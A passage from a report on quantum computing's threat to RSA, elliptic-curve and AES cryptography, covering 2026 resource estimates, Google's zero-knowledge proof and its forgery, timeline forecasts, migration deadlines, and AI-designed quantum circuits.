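The first half of the calculation doesn't depend on the public key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after learning the key. This matters for Bitcoin, where a payment can reveal a public key shortly before the network records the transaction. Recording takes 10 minutes on average, but the time varies. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography* gives the attacker about a 41% chance of finishing first.

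Other researchers have since confirmed that circuits of this size exist. Most of the algorithm consists of 28 repetitions of one subroutine, which adds two points on the curve. Schrottenloher designed his own version of the subroutine and published it in full. It needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people and AI agents competed to improve the same subroutine. By late July, the best circuit's score, its qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli gate count, was less than half Google's. Eli Ben-Sasson, the chief executive of StarkWare, whose researchers took part, told The Block that every predicted date for breaking this cryptography should therefore be earlier (*Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack*, 2026). But nearly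 all of the improvement came from using fewer gates. The winning circuit uses 1,151 logical qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's smaller circuit, so the computer would finish sooner but would have to be almost as large. A version that fits into the full algorithm also needs about 30% more Toffoli gates than the contest circuit.

### The neutral-atom estimate

On the day Google announced its figures, researchers from Caltech and the company Oratomic argued that a machine with far fewer qubits could break today's encryption, though much more slowly. Their paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presents a design for a neutral-atom computer based on Google's gate counts.

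Because the machine can move its atoms, it can use codes that protect many logical qubits together. One of the team's codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical qubits, not counting the extra atoms needed for error checks. That is fewer than four physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 1,352 for each active logical qubit in Gidney's design.

The smallest design has 9,739 physical qubits. A more balanced one has 11,961 and would take about 264 days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Most of this time is spent on error checks, which Cain and colleagues assume take a millisecond per round. The circuit has 90 million Toffoli gates, and each needs about 250 rounds, or a quarter of a second. By the same formula, the smallest design would take about two and a half years.

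A faster design with about 26,000 qubits would take 10 days by running up to 130 Toffoli gates at once. Cain and colleagues call this estimate preliminary. It uses codes from a paper they had not yet published, and simulations of the parallel method had covered only about ten simultaneous operations. For RSA-2048, a machine of this type would need about 102,000 qubits and 97 days.

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
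|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| RSA-2048 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | About a month | Superconducting, with distant connections |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms, parallel gates |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3 days | Cat qubits |
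| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | 11,961 | 264 days | Neutral atoms |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | About 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms, parallel gates |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits |

The largest error-corrected experiments on atoms have used only about 500, far fewer than ten thousand. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but they didn't compute with it. If error checks take several milliseconds, as they did in a recent experiment, the 264 days could easily become years. The 11,961-qubit design would also need a physical error rate of about 0.07% to have a 90% chance of success, and the logical error rates are extrapolated from simulations.

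The paper's nine authors all own shares in Oratomic, according to Crypto Valley Journal. They include John Preskill, whose general views on quantum hardware appear earlier in this report. Their calculation is detailed enough for others to check, but it assumes that engineers can combine many separate achievements in one machine without much loss of performance in any of them.

### How this compares with IBM's plans

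Google's smaller circuit needs 90 million Toffoli gates, close to the 100 million gates IBM plans for Starling. But it needs up to 1,200 logical qubits, six times Starling's 200.

Even the gate budget may be too small, because Toffoli gates are only part of the circuit. Google's subroutine has up to 17 million operations of all kinds, or about 480 million over 28 repetitions. If IBM's figure of 100 million includes the easier gates too, Starling could do only about a fifth of the calculation.

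Researchers can shorten a run much more easily than they can reduce the number of qubits it needs. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides the calculation into 102 runs of 11.9 million Toffoli gates each, but every run still needs 1,246 logical qubits. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) instead reduces the requirement to 835 logical qubits. That is still four times Starling's capacity, and by the paper's formula the calculation would take about 2 billion Toffoli gates.

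Starling would be about the right size for an easier test that Pappalardo and colleagues propose, a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem. Solving it takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per run. Classical computers can already solve this problem, so success would demonstrate Shor's algorithm without posing a new threat. IBM's later machine, Blue Jay, would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion gates, enough of both for Google's elliptic-curve circuits if IBM builds it as planned.

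### Why Google kept its circuits secret

Google's researchers published the full details of their earlier work on breaking RSA, but this time they withheld the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), they say they consulted the US government and wanted to avoid giving "a roadmap for bad actors". Security researchers often delay publishing the details of a software flaw until the developer has fixed it. Google's reasoning is the same, but replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take years instead of months.

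Keeping the size of the threat secret would have been dangerous too, since people who think an attack needs a much larger computer may delay protecting themselves. But without the circuits, nobody could check Google's numbers. The company therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing others that a statement is true without revealing why.

The proof concerns a program that reads the secret circuit, tests it on about 9,000 random inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The program generates the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't choose easy ones. Anyone can verify, without seeing the circuit, that the program ran and that the circuit passed. The proof covers only the point-addition subroutine, though. Multiplying by 28 to get the gate count of the whole algorithm is standard, but the figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on Google's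 hardware assumptions, which the proof can't confirm.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits showed that the program could be fooled. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a forged proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted the proof. Bugs in the program had let the company hide nearly 6 million Toffoli gates and use operations that a real quantum circuit can't perform. The zero-knowledge mathematics worked correctly, but it only guaranteed that the flawed program had run.

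Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says the company's scientific claims are unaffected. But the forgery showed that the original proof was weaker evidence than it seemed, because anyone who knew about the bugs could have forged an equally convincing one. Schrottenloher's open circuits are now better evidence for the estimate, since other researchers can inspect them and they need almost the same resources.

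His work also suggests that keeping Google's circuits secret achieved little. He published comparable circuits less than three months after Google's announcement, and the ECDSA.Fail contest, which used Google's public checking software, then produced better ones. Trail of Bits argues that open publication would have made it easier for others to build on the work, and that a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual disclosure. Nobody had a machine that could have run the circuits in those three months, which weakens any reply from Google that even a short delay helps defenders.

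### Why AES is far less exposed

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. AES, the most common symmetric cipher, protects most stored files and web traffic. It has no public key for an attacker to work backwards from, and nobody knows how to break it with Shor's algorithm. The main quantum threat to AES is Grover's algorithm, which would search through the possible keys.

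AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ keys, so Grover's algorithm takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, and *Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025) therefore gives it 64 bits of quantum security. A large group of classical computers can try 2⁶⁴ keys, but 2⁶⁴ Grover steps would take far longer, because each step has to run the whole cipher on error-corrected qubits and the steps have to follow one another. Even at one step per microsecond, which is faster than a single Toffoli gate in Google's estimate, the search would take nearly 600,000 years.

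The number of machines needed grows as the square of the speedup, so finishing in one year would take about 340 billion quantum computers, each still running at that impossible speed.

NIST, the US standards agency, takes this into account by assuming a limit on how many gates an attacker can run in sequence. *Quantum Circuit Realization and Grover Cryptanalysis of the Hybrid ARX-SPN Cipher GFSPX* (2026) explains that NIST's lowest limit, 2⁴⁰ gates, represents about a year of computing. According to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026), researchers have reduced the estimated number of gates needed to break AES-128 to about 2¹⁵⁷ divided by this limit. A one-year attack would therefore take about 2¹¹⁷ gates across all the machines, compared with about 2²⁹ for Google's elliptic-curve circuits.

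Researchers may further reduce the computing resources needed to attack AES, but they can't eliminate most of them by improving Grover's algorithm, which is already essentially optimal for unstructured search. Someone could still discover a weakness in AES itself that a quantum or classical computer could exploit. Users who want a larger security margin can switch to AES-256, which would take about 2¹²⁸ Grover steps to break.

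When a browser connects to a website, the two typically use public-key cryptography to agree on a new AES key. If they use only elliptic curves for this, an attacker who breaks the exchange learns the AES key and can read all the traffic without attacking AES.

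## When might encryption be broken, and how long does replacing it take?

Forecasts of when someone will build a code-breaking quantum computer run from 2029 to the late 2050s, partly because forecasters disagree about how quickly the hardware will improve and partly because they are answering different questions. Some mean a machine that can break an RSA-2048 key within a day, and others mean one that can break an elliptic-curve key. One popular forecasting question is about factoring numbers much smaller than those used in today's RSA keys.

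### Extrapolating hardware trends

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, fitted exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020. To combine the two trends, they calculated how many logical qubits a machine's physical qubits could in theory support with a surface code. For a physical error rate p, each logical qubit takes

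[4 log(√10 p/10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01/p) + 1]²

physical qubits. At one error per thousand gates, this is (4 × 15.5 + 1)² = 63², or about 4,000. They assumed that breaking RSA-2048 takes about 4,100 logical qubits, which comes to some 16 million physical ones.

Their median date for reaching this target was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. They considered even this forecast optimistic because it assumes that exponential growth will continue and that one machine can have both the most qubits and the lowest error rate.

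Hardware hasn't improved faster than they forecast. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits and an average error of 0.079%, scores about 0.03 logical qubits on their formula, and they expected a score of 1 in early 2030. The formula assumes a surface code, so it is only a rough guide to an ion machine. But the estimated number of qubits needed to break encryption has fallen. Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million physical qubits at the same error rate, about an eighteenth of the 16 million.

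Sevilla and Riedel's median dates for 1 and 4,100 logical qubits are 20 years apart, which implies a doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a target 18 times smaller brings the median forward by about seven years, to 2043. The same adjustment moves the early end of the range from 2039 to about 2035. The fixed target was therefore the forecast's main weakness, though there was also little data. When Sevilla and Riedel used only machines from 2014 onwards, the dates came out much earlier.

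A newer forecast, *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), simulates many possible futures for a machine that could break the elliptic-curve cryptography Bitcoin and Ethereum use. In its model, qubit counts double every 1 to 2.5 years and the number of qubits required halves every 4 to 20 years. Once there are enough physical qubits, engineers need another 2 to 12 years to turn them into a working fault-tolerant computer. This model alone gives a date of around 2052, while expert surveys centre on 2038 to 2040. *Quantum Horizon* gives the two methods equal weight, which results in about a one-in-six chance of such a machine by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

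The combined median, 2046, falls between the two peaks, in years that are not especially likely under either method. The chance that encryption can be broken by 2035 rises from 8% to 24% as the surveys' weight rises from a quarter to three-quarters.

Their assumption about how fast the number of qubits needed will fall looks too cautious on past evidence. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the 2012 estimate for RSA-2048 as a billion physical qubits. Gidney's estimate 13 years later was about a thousandth of that, which means the number halved about every 16 months. But Gidney sees no way to cut it another tenfold on the same kind of hardware, so assuming a slower decline is defensible unless machines with better connections or movable qubits work as their designers hope.

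### Surveys, forecasting platforms and roadmaps

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation, has surveyed quantum computing experts since 2019. It asks them how likely someone is, within a given number of years, to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, gives the answers of 26 experts. On average, they put the chance at 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15.

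Each expert chose a band of probabilities, such as 30 to 70%. The low end of each range here is the average of the bottoms of those bands, and the high end is the average of the tops, so the ranges aren't margins of error. A year earlier, the ten-year range was 19 to 34%, according to Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*.

About ten of the 26 experts would have to move up into the 30 to 70% band to produce the 15-point rise. Each move raises the top of that expert's range from 30 to 70%, which adds only 1.5 points to the average. The security consultant Marin Ivezic therefore overstates the problem when he argues, in a review also headed *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), that two or three people changing bands could produce a dramatic shift in so small a survey. A change in who answered could have contributed to the rise, since there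 were 32 respondents the year before.

The wording of the survey question matters more. Gidney's machine would take about five days to factor an RSA-2048 number and the neutral-atom design 97 days, so neither would count in the survey, although either would seriously threaten a valuable key. The survey also leaves out elliptic curves, which a smaller machine should be able to break. Both choices make its dates too late as estimates of when deployed cryptography first becomes breakable. Ivezic adds that the experts answered before the low estimates of early 2026 appeared and that none of them was based in China.

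The forecasts may also be too early. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe security products. Experts have been too early before, or at least their views have been less steady than the recent rise suggests. Sevilla and Riedel cite an earlier survey in which almost a quarter of the experts thought a quantum computer was likely to break RSA-2048 by 2030.

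Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its question *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* concerns the first use of such a machine to factor one of the "RSA numbers", a list that RSA's developers published as a challenge. In November 2026, the estimate of its 136 forecasters was March 2035. The smallest number on the list has only 330 bits, and classical computers factored it in 1991, so a quantum computer could resolve the question years before it threatened a 2048-bit key. Forecasters may also wait decades to find out whether they were right, which gives them less reason to be careful.

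A second question on the site, *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020), is about 2048-bit RSA. The median forecast in October 2024 was July 2040, but the question had only 40 forecasters. An attack could also be useful to a government long before it cost less than $1,000.

Quantum computing companies' roadmaps give target dates for building machines of a certain size, not for breaking encryption, and companies publish these dates partly to attract customers and investors. IBM's planned Blue Jay computer would be large enough to run Google's circuits for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, but it isn't due before 2033.

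Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long worked on post-quantum schemes, gives the earliest dates of any forecaster here. In April 2026 he repeated estimates from a 2023 talk and said that other forecasters commonly ignore advances in algorithms (Bernstein 2026).

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel | 2020 | About 4,100 logical qubits, enough for RSA-2048 | Median 2050 |
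| Bernstein | 2023 | RSA-2048 broken | 50% by 2029 in secret, 50% by 2032 in public |
| Mosca and Piani | Published March 2026 | RSA-2048 factored in under 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years |
| Gershteyn and Alber | June 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve broken | About 17% by 2035, 60% by 2050 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | Any RSA challenge number factored by Shor's algorithm | March 2035 |

### How views changed in 2026

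When Google publicised Gidney's estimate in 2025, it recommended that organisations follow NIST's timetable, which runs to 2035. On 25 March 2026, Google set itself a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography (*Cloudflare Joins Google*, 2026). Within days, Google announced its lower estimate for elliptic curves, and the 10,000-qubit neutral-atom design appeared. On 7 April, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, cited both results when it adopted the same deadline (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare also reported that the technology chief of IBM's Quantum Safe business couldn't rule out attacks on a few very valuable targets as early as 2029.

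A company's deadline for replacing its encryption may be earlier than the date it expects a code-breaking machine. If it saw only a 10% chance of such a machine by 2030, it might still want to be ready by 2029, because the damage would be so great. Cloudflare infers from Google's emphasis on signatures that Google is worried about 2030, but Google may be starting with the slowest part of the work.

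Metaculus measures changing opinion more directly. In July 2025, its estimate for the RSA-numbers question was January 2040, with half the probability between 2032 and 2056, so the date moved almost five years closer in 16 months. But Gershteyn and Alber knew about Google's result and still put the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035 at one in six.

The most widely repeated remark came slightly earlier, in November 2025, when Aaronson wrote that he now considered it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election in November 2028. People on Twitter presented this as a sceptic giving in and as support for the roadmap of one company, IonQ. Aaronson later clarified that factoring 15 into 3 × 5 would count, and that by "live possibility" he meant only that he couldn't confidently rule it out. He thinks anyone who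 is nearly certain that quantum computers will break 2048-bit keys within three to five years is overconfident.

Secrecy makes all these dates harder to judge. Aaronson warned in December 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what an attack requires, and Google withheld its circuits three months later. Bernstein allows for three years between a secret machine and a public one. According to Ivezic, most of the 22 experts who answered the Global Risk Institute's question about covert research thought such research could change the timeline by two years or more.

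### Why factoring records give little warning

The records people usually cite for factoring with Shor's algorithm are 15 and 21, set about ten years apart. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (Cook, 2025) shows how absurd it is to extrapolate from them. The increase from 15 to 21 is about half a bit in a decade, and at that rate reaching 2048-bit numbers would take another 40,000 years.

Quantum factoring records have barely moved because Shor's algorithm needs error correction for anything but tiny numbers. At one error per thousand gates, a program with 10,000 gates runs without an error about once in 22,000 attempts, and an attack on a real key takes billions of gates. Hardware can therefore improve greatly without factoring a larger number. Aaronson compares dismissing the field because of these records to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't yet produced even a small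 nuclear explosion.

Records for breaking small keys can also be meaningless. In 2026 a competition called the QDay Prize awarded one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000, for finding a 15-bit elliptic-curve key with a quantum computer. Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, reports that a programmer replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got equally good results. A 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values, and classical software can check each one instantly, so thousands of random guesses have a good chance of including the right one. The organisers have since accepted Gidney's criticism.

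Once error correction works at scale, there could be little useful warning before encryption is broken. The first impressive quantum factoring record would be a number larger than any factored classically. The classical record, set in 2020, is 829 bits. In a circuit like Gidney's, the logical qubits grow roughly in proportion to the number's length and the Toffoli gates roughly as its cube, so an 830-bit number would take about 570 logical qubits and 430 million Toffoli gates. Google's smaller elliptic-curve circuit takes up to 1,200 logical qubits but only 90 million Toffoli gates. A machine that broke the classical record could therefore run programs long enough to attack a Bitcoin key, but would need about twice as many logical qubits to do it. At the growth rates Gershteyn and Alber assume, that doubling would take between one and two and a half years.

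Factoring 15 with full error correction would come much earlier than breaking encryption, because it takes only around ten logical qubits. A code-breaking machine would have to be about a hundred times larger. Aaronson expects "smooth sailing" from 15 to larger numbers, but says he doesn't know how fast. In the meantime, error rates and numbers of logical qubits are much better signs of progress than the size of the number factored.

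### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and store it until a quantum computer can reveal the keys. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It matters for anything that must stay secret for years, such as medical records, diplomatic messages or the names of intelligence sources.

Michele Mosca, the co-author of the expert survey, expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker has a code-breaking machine. There is a problem if

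x + y > z.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 6 years and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away. Since 10 + 6 is more than 12, some of the data it sends before the migration ends will become readable while they still need to be secret. The usual conclusion is that its data are already exposed, but the data at risk are those it sends later in the migration. If it starts in 2026, it will finish in 2032, and the quantum computer will arrive in 2038. A message sent in 2026 needs protection only until 2036, so it is safe. A message sent in 2031 with the old encryption must stay secret until 2041, but anyone who recorded it can read it in 2038. Everything the organisation sends with the old encryption between 2028 and 2032 has this problem. To avoid it, the organisation would have to finish in two years instead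 of six, or have started four years earlier.

Nobody knows z, but one can still use the inequality by estimating probabilities for it. This organisation's data could be exposed while it still needs protection if a machine that can break the encryption appears within 16 years, by 2042. The surveyed experts put the chance of one within 15 years at more than half, and Gershteyn and Alber put it at about 30% by 2040. Few organisations would accept even the lower risk for important data.

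An attacker with a faster machine could read more old traffic, because computers usually agree on a new key for each connection. A neutral-atom machine that took 264 days per elliptic-curve key would break one or two a year. Cloudflare expects the owner of such a machine to target long-lived keys instead, such as those that authorise software updates. A superconducting machine that took 20 minutes per key could break about 26,000 a year. Its owner might prefer to decrypt recorded traffic, because the victims could not detect this.

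### The new standards and the deadlines

NIST ran an open competition for post-quantum schemes from 2016 to 2024. The main winner for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on the difficulty of solving a large system of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. The system would be easy to solve without the errors, but with them nobody knows an efficient method, classical or quantum. Web browsers combine the results of ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. A companion scheme, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures, which prove that a message, program or website is genuine.

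In 2024 NIST said it would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. On 22 June 2026 President Trump moved some of these deadlines earlier with Executive Order 14412. *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* (Goldberg and Voci, 2026) describes the order. Goldberg and Voci work at Cloudflare, which has to meet the new requirements. Ivezic summarises the Canadian and European plans.

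| Who | Deadline | What they should have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Cloudflare | 2029 | Vulnerable cryptography in their own systems |
| US federal agencies | End of 2030 | Key agreement in their most sensitive systems |
| US federal agencies | End of 2031 | Signatures in the same systems |
| US federal contractors | End of 2030, under rules still to be made | Cryptography that doesn't meet the new standards |
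| US national security systems | 2030 to 2033 | Set separately by the National Security Agency |
| Critical infrastructure in the EU | End of 2030 | Vulnerable encryption |
| Canadian federal departments | End of 2031 | Cryptography in high-priority systems |

The US order sets no deadline for private companies, hospitals or local governments. It relies on federal purchasing to change the products everyone else buys. It also doesn't define "transition". Goldberg and Voci warn that a server might support ML-KEM but still accept the old method, so an attacker who controls the connection could force it to use the old one. Something similar happened with SSLv3, an obsolete web encryption protocol that servers kept for compatibility. Attackers used it to get around newer protection, and switching it off everywhere took years after the flaw became known in 2014.

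### Why signatures and devices lag

The web has moved quickly to post-quantum key agreement, which more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare used by June 2026. This is a favourable sample, because in 2022 Cloudflare turned the feature on for all the websites it serves, so a visitor needs only an up-to-date browser. The figure also covers only the connection from the browser to Cloudflare, not traffic inside company networks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still lists email and databases among the products for which post-quantum support isn't widely available.

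The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started, partly because harvesting encrypted data doesn't help an attacker forge signatures. An attacker can't fake a website's identity check after it has happened, so post-quantum signatures bring no benefit until a code-breaking machine exists. Once one does, forged signatures could do more harm than leaked data. Someone who forged the signature on an automatic update could install any program on every machine that trusted it.

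Signatures are also harder to replace. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Opening a web page securely takes several signatures. Cloudflare and Google Chrome are working on a remedy called Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority combines many certificates into a tree of short digital fingerprints and signs only the top. A website then proves that its certificate belongs to the tree by sending one fingerprint for each level. For a million certificates, that is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

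The change also requires coordinated upgrades to browsers, servers, certificate authorities and the public logs that record certificates. Afterwards, administrators have to switch off the old signatures, then replace any passwords and access tokens that passed through the vulnerable systems. Cloudflare began preparing for post-quantum cryptography in 2019 and expects to finish in 2029. If one of the earliest and most capable adopters needs ten years, the six years in the example above may be optimistic for a government department or a bank.

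Embedded devices take even longer to migrate. A car, router or industrial controller typically checks software updates against a public key that the manufacturer installed at the factory. If that key is in permanent memory, or if the chip is too small for the larger post-quantum signatures, the owner has to replace the device. Mosca's inequality applies here with the device's working life in place of the data's secrecy period. A controller installed in 2028 and kept for 15 years will have to resist forged updates until 2043. CISA also lists routers, firewalls and the special hardware that stores signing keys as still in transition, so many buyers can't yet get a suitable replacement.

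Replacing encryption is harder for cryptocurrencies because nobody can order their users to upgrade. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that Bitcoin could complete a migration between 2029 and 2031 if it started promptly in 2026, and they see agreement among its users as a bigger obstacle than the technology. About 6 million bitcoins, 30% of the supply, have public keys that anyone can already see. The owners of some 3.7 million of these could move them to safer addresses once such addresses exist. The other 2.3 million appear to be dormant or lost. If their owners no longer have the private keys, someone with a quantum computer may be the first person able to move them.

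## Is AI speeding up quantum computing?

AI is shortening quantum programs much faster than it is helping to build the machines that would run them. Language models have redesigned some important circuits to use several times fewer gates and, in a few cases, far fewer qubits. AI also does some of the decoding and control on real hardware, but nobody has shown that this will bring a large fault-tolerant quantum computer sooner.

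### Decoding errors

Finding the most likely errors from a set of error checks is NP-hard in general, so practical decoders approximate the answer. Programmers usually write a fast decoder for one type of error-correcting code and assume fairly simple noise. A neural network can instead learn from examples of check results, including results caused by errors that affect several qubits together.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit used a neural network to decode errors in the surface code. On recorded data from Google's Sycamore processor, it made about 6% fewer errors than an accurate but slow conventional decoder and about 30% fewer than a fast one. But it was too slow to correct a superconducting computer while it ran. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, AlphaQubit 2 (2025) fixed this by decoding at a rate of less than a microsecond per round. It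 also handles larger codes and the colour code, for which fast, accurate decoders had been hard to find. Other researchers have trained neural decoders for compact codes that connect distant qubits.

Those new codes may matter more than the extra accuracy. Engineers can use a code only if they can decode it quickly, so a good decoder for a compact code could greatly reduce the number of physical qubits a machine needs. But Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the long-term benefits as speculative.

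Conventional decoders are improving too. Lupa.cz reports that IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, decoded errors in real time on one standard processor. The test circuits had up to 408 logical qubits and more than 31.5 million operations. No existing machine has that many logical qubits, so IonQ must have simulated the check results. Decoding added 0.02% to 0.3% to the running time, so a faster AI decoder could save IonQ at most 0.3%. AI has more to offer superconducting computers, which leave far less time for decoding because their rounds are thousands of times shorter.

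### Keeping the hardware running

The lasers that control a neutral-atom computer have to stay at precise frequencies. When one drifts too far, it loses its lock, and the machine can stop until somebody fixes it. OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* describes a test on a QuEra machine in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, recovered the lock 695 times out of 700, typically within six seconds. QuEra says an expert takes minutes. It also says its first round of work with Claude took weeks and the second took one night.

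This is a solid result on real hardware. It should make quantum computers cheaper to operate, but it doesn't make their gates more accurate or give them more qubits. QuEra expects the method to work on other parts of the machine, but The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the company gave no test results for them.

AI control could also reduce the physical errors themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning used the results of error checks to keep a processor's control settings stable in real time. Even a modest reduction could be valuable, because the logical error rate depends on a high power of the physical error rate. For a distance-25 code the power is 13, so cutting physical errors by 20% would cut logical errors about 18-fold.

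Berkeley Lab tested automated circuit design on IBM's 133-qubit Torino processor. The software adapted circuits to the hardware's noise and rerouted one around a simulated failure. This makes better use of an imperfect chip, but engineers still have to improve the hardware.

### Designing circuits for error correction

Error correction needs many small circuits, for example to prepare a logical qubit or move it from one code to another. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly improve programs that generate such circuits. A separate program checked each circuit against an exhaustive list of faults, which a classical computer can do because the circuits use only Clifford gates. The model found fault-tolerant circuits for every type of task the researchers set.

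*Lower-depth local encoding circuits for the surface code* (2025) presents circuits that were designed without AI. A note added to the paper in late 2026 states that humans are "no longer competitive with LLMs in this area", and that what would have been a week's work and a follow-up paper a year earlier now takes a single prompt to Claude.

In its own white paper, the German start-up QC Design reports larger tests of its AI system, Meridian. Across more than 100 simulated tasks, according to Lupa.cz, Meridian's designs had a median logical error rate 14.6 times lower than the best published methods. Compared with an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, the median reduction was only 43%, less than a factor of two. A general-purpose model therefore seems to get most of the improvement without Meridian's specialised tools.

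Infleqtion went further and ran an AI-designed operation on a quantum computer. The company says GPT-5.6 Sol found a version of the operation that needs about half as many two-qubit gates as an earlier design. Infleqtion used it in its experiment with 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, which ran about a thousand operations and produced a signal roughly a thousand times stronger than the background noise. Saving gates was especially useful because the code could detect errors but not correct them. At an error rate of 0.5% per gate, for example, a circuit with 400 gates finishes without an error 13% of the time, and one with 200 gates 37% of the time. But Lupa.cz's report of the claim doesn't identify the earlier design, so it is hard to tell how many gates a human expert would have saved.

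### The October 2026 study by Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to design circuits with AI. Claude Mythos 5 worked from written specifications for eight subroutines used in chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation, number theory and numerical computing, and wrote each circuit as a Python program. An automated evaluator checked whether the circuit worked and scored it by multiplying its number of logical qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. Claude used the result to write the next version, with no human input between rounds.

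In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published designs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports improvements in the combined score ranging from 4.1-fold for a chemistry routine to more than 9,100-fold for a decoder. The decoder is part of the optimisation algorithm Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI) and processes Hermitian codes, a family of classical error-correcting codes. Its qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79, so its gate count must have fallen by a factor of about 115.

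The clearest example of the kind of idea Claude contributed is the eighth task, modular inversion, a type of division that takes up most of the work of adding two points on an elliptic curve. A fast classical method, divsteps, uses many small steps, and the operation at each step depends on the current numbers. Quantum circuits have to be reversible, so it must be possible to recover each step's input from its output. If a step halves even numbers, and adds 1 to odd numbers before halving them, then 5 and 6 both become 3, and the input can't be recovered from the 3 alone. The usual solution is to store a record of every choice, which takes extra qubits.

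Claude found a way to recover the choices in divsteps from the numbers that remain. Its first rules worked for small numbers but failed for 256-bit ones, so it went back to the algebra and derived a formula. The search took 53 hours. The researchers wrote the initial instructions and occasionally prompted Claude to think more broadly, because in early experiments it had tended to prefer familiar approaches and doubt its own improvements. Claude checked the formula in large simulations and formalised the main mathematical claims in Lean, a system for verifying proofs, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the whole circuit.

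Nobody has run any of the eight designs on a quantum computer, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. The circuits are fault-tolerant only in the sense that they are meant for a fault-tolerant machine. They assume working logical qubits and do not include the error correction needed to produce them.

### How strong were the reference designs?

The largest improvements are a poor guide to how much AI can improve well-studied algorithms. DQI was only introduced in 2024, so researchers are unlikely to have spent long optimising its Hermitian-code decoder before Claude reduced the resources it needs 9,100-fold. Chemistry algorithms have had much more attention. Over eight years, many research groups reduced the estimate for simulating FeMoco from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates to about 340 million. Claude improved the score least on the chemistry routine.

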